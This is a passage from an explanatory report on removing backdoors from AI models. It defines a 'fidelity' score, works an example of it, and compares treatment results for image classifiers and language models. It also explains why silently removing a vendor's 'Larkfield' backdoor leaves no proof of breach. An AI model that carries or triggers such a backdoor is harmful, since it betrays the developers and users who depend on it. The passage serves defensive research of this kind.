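To compare such methods, the program used a score called fidelity, which rewards removing the backdoor and penalizes damage to the model:

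fidelity = (share of successful attacks eliminated) × (share of normal performance kept).

If a treatment reduces successful attacks from 80 to 20 percent, it eliminates three-quarters of them. If accuracy on ordinary tasks falls from 90 to 81 percent, the model keeps nine-tenths of its performance. The fidelity is then 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

Reese and colleagues report good results for image classifiers. In one comparison, attacks worked only 7 percent of the time after the best treatment, with little loss of accuracy. This treatment corrected the model's activations while the model was running, and its developers had trained it on many known backdoored classifiers.

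Large language models were much harder to repair. On the program's leaderboard in late December 2024, the treatment with the highest fidelity still left attacks working about 66 percent of the time. Another reduced the rate to about 41 percent, but the models' score on a general knowledge test fell to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four answers. Reese and colleagues write that developers can't be certain a treated model is completely clean.

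A developer could apply such a treatment to every model as a precaution if the loss of quality were small enough. But if the treatment removed the Larkfield backdoor without finding it, the developer would have no proof that the vendor had broken its contract. The developer would have no reason to stop buying from the vendor or to warn the vendor's other customers, and the next delivery could contain the same examples.
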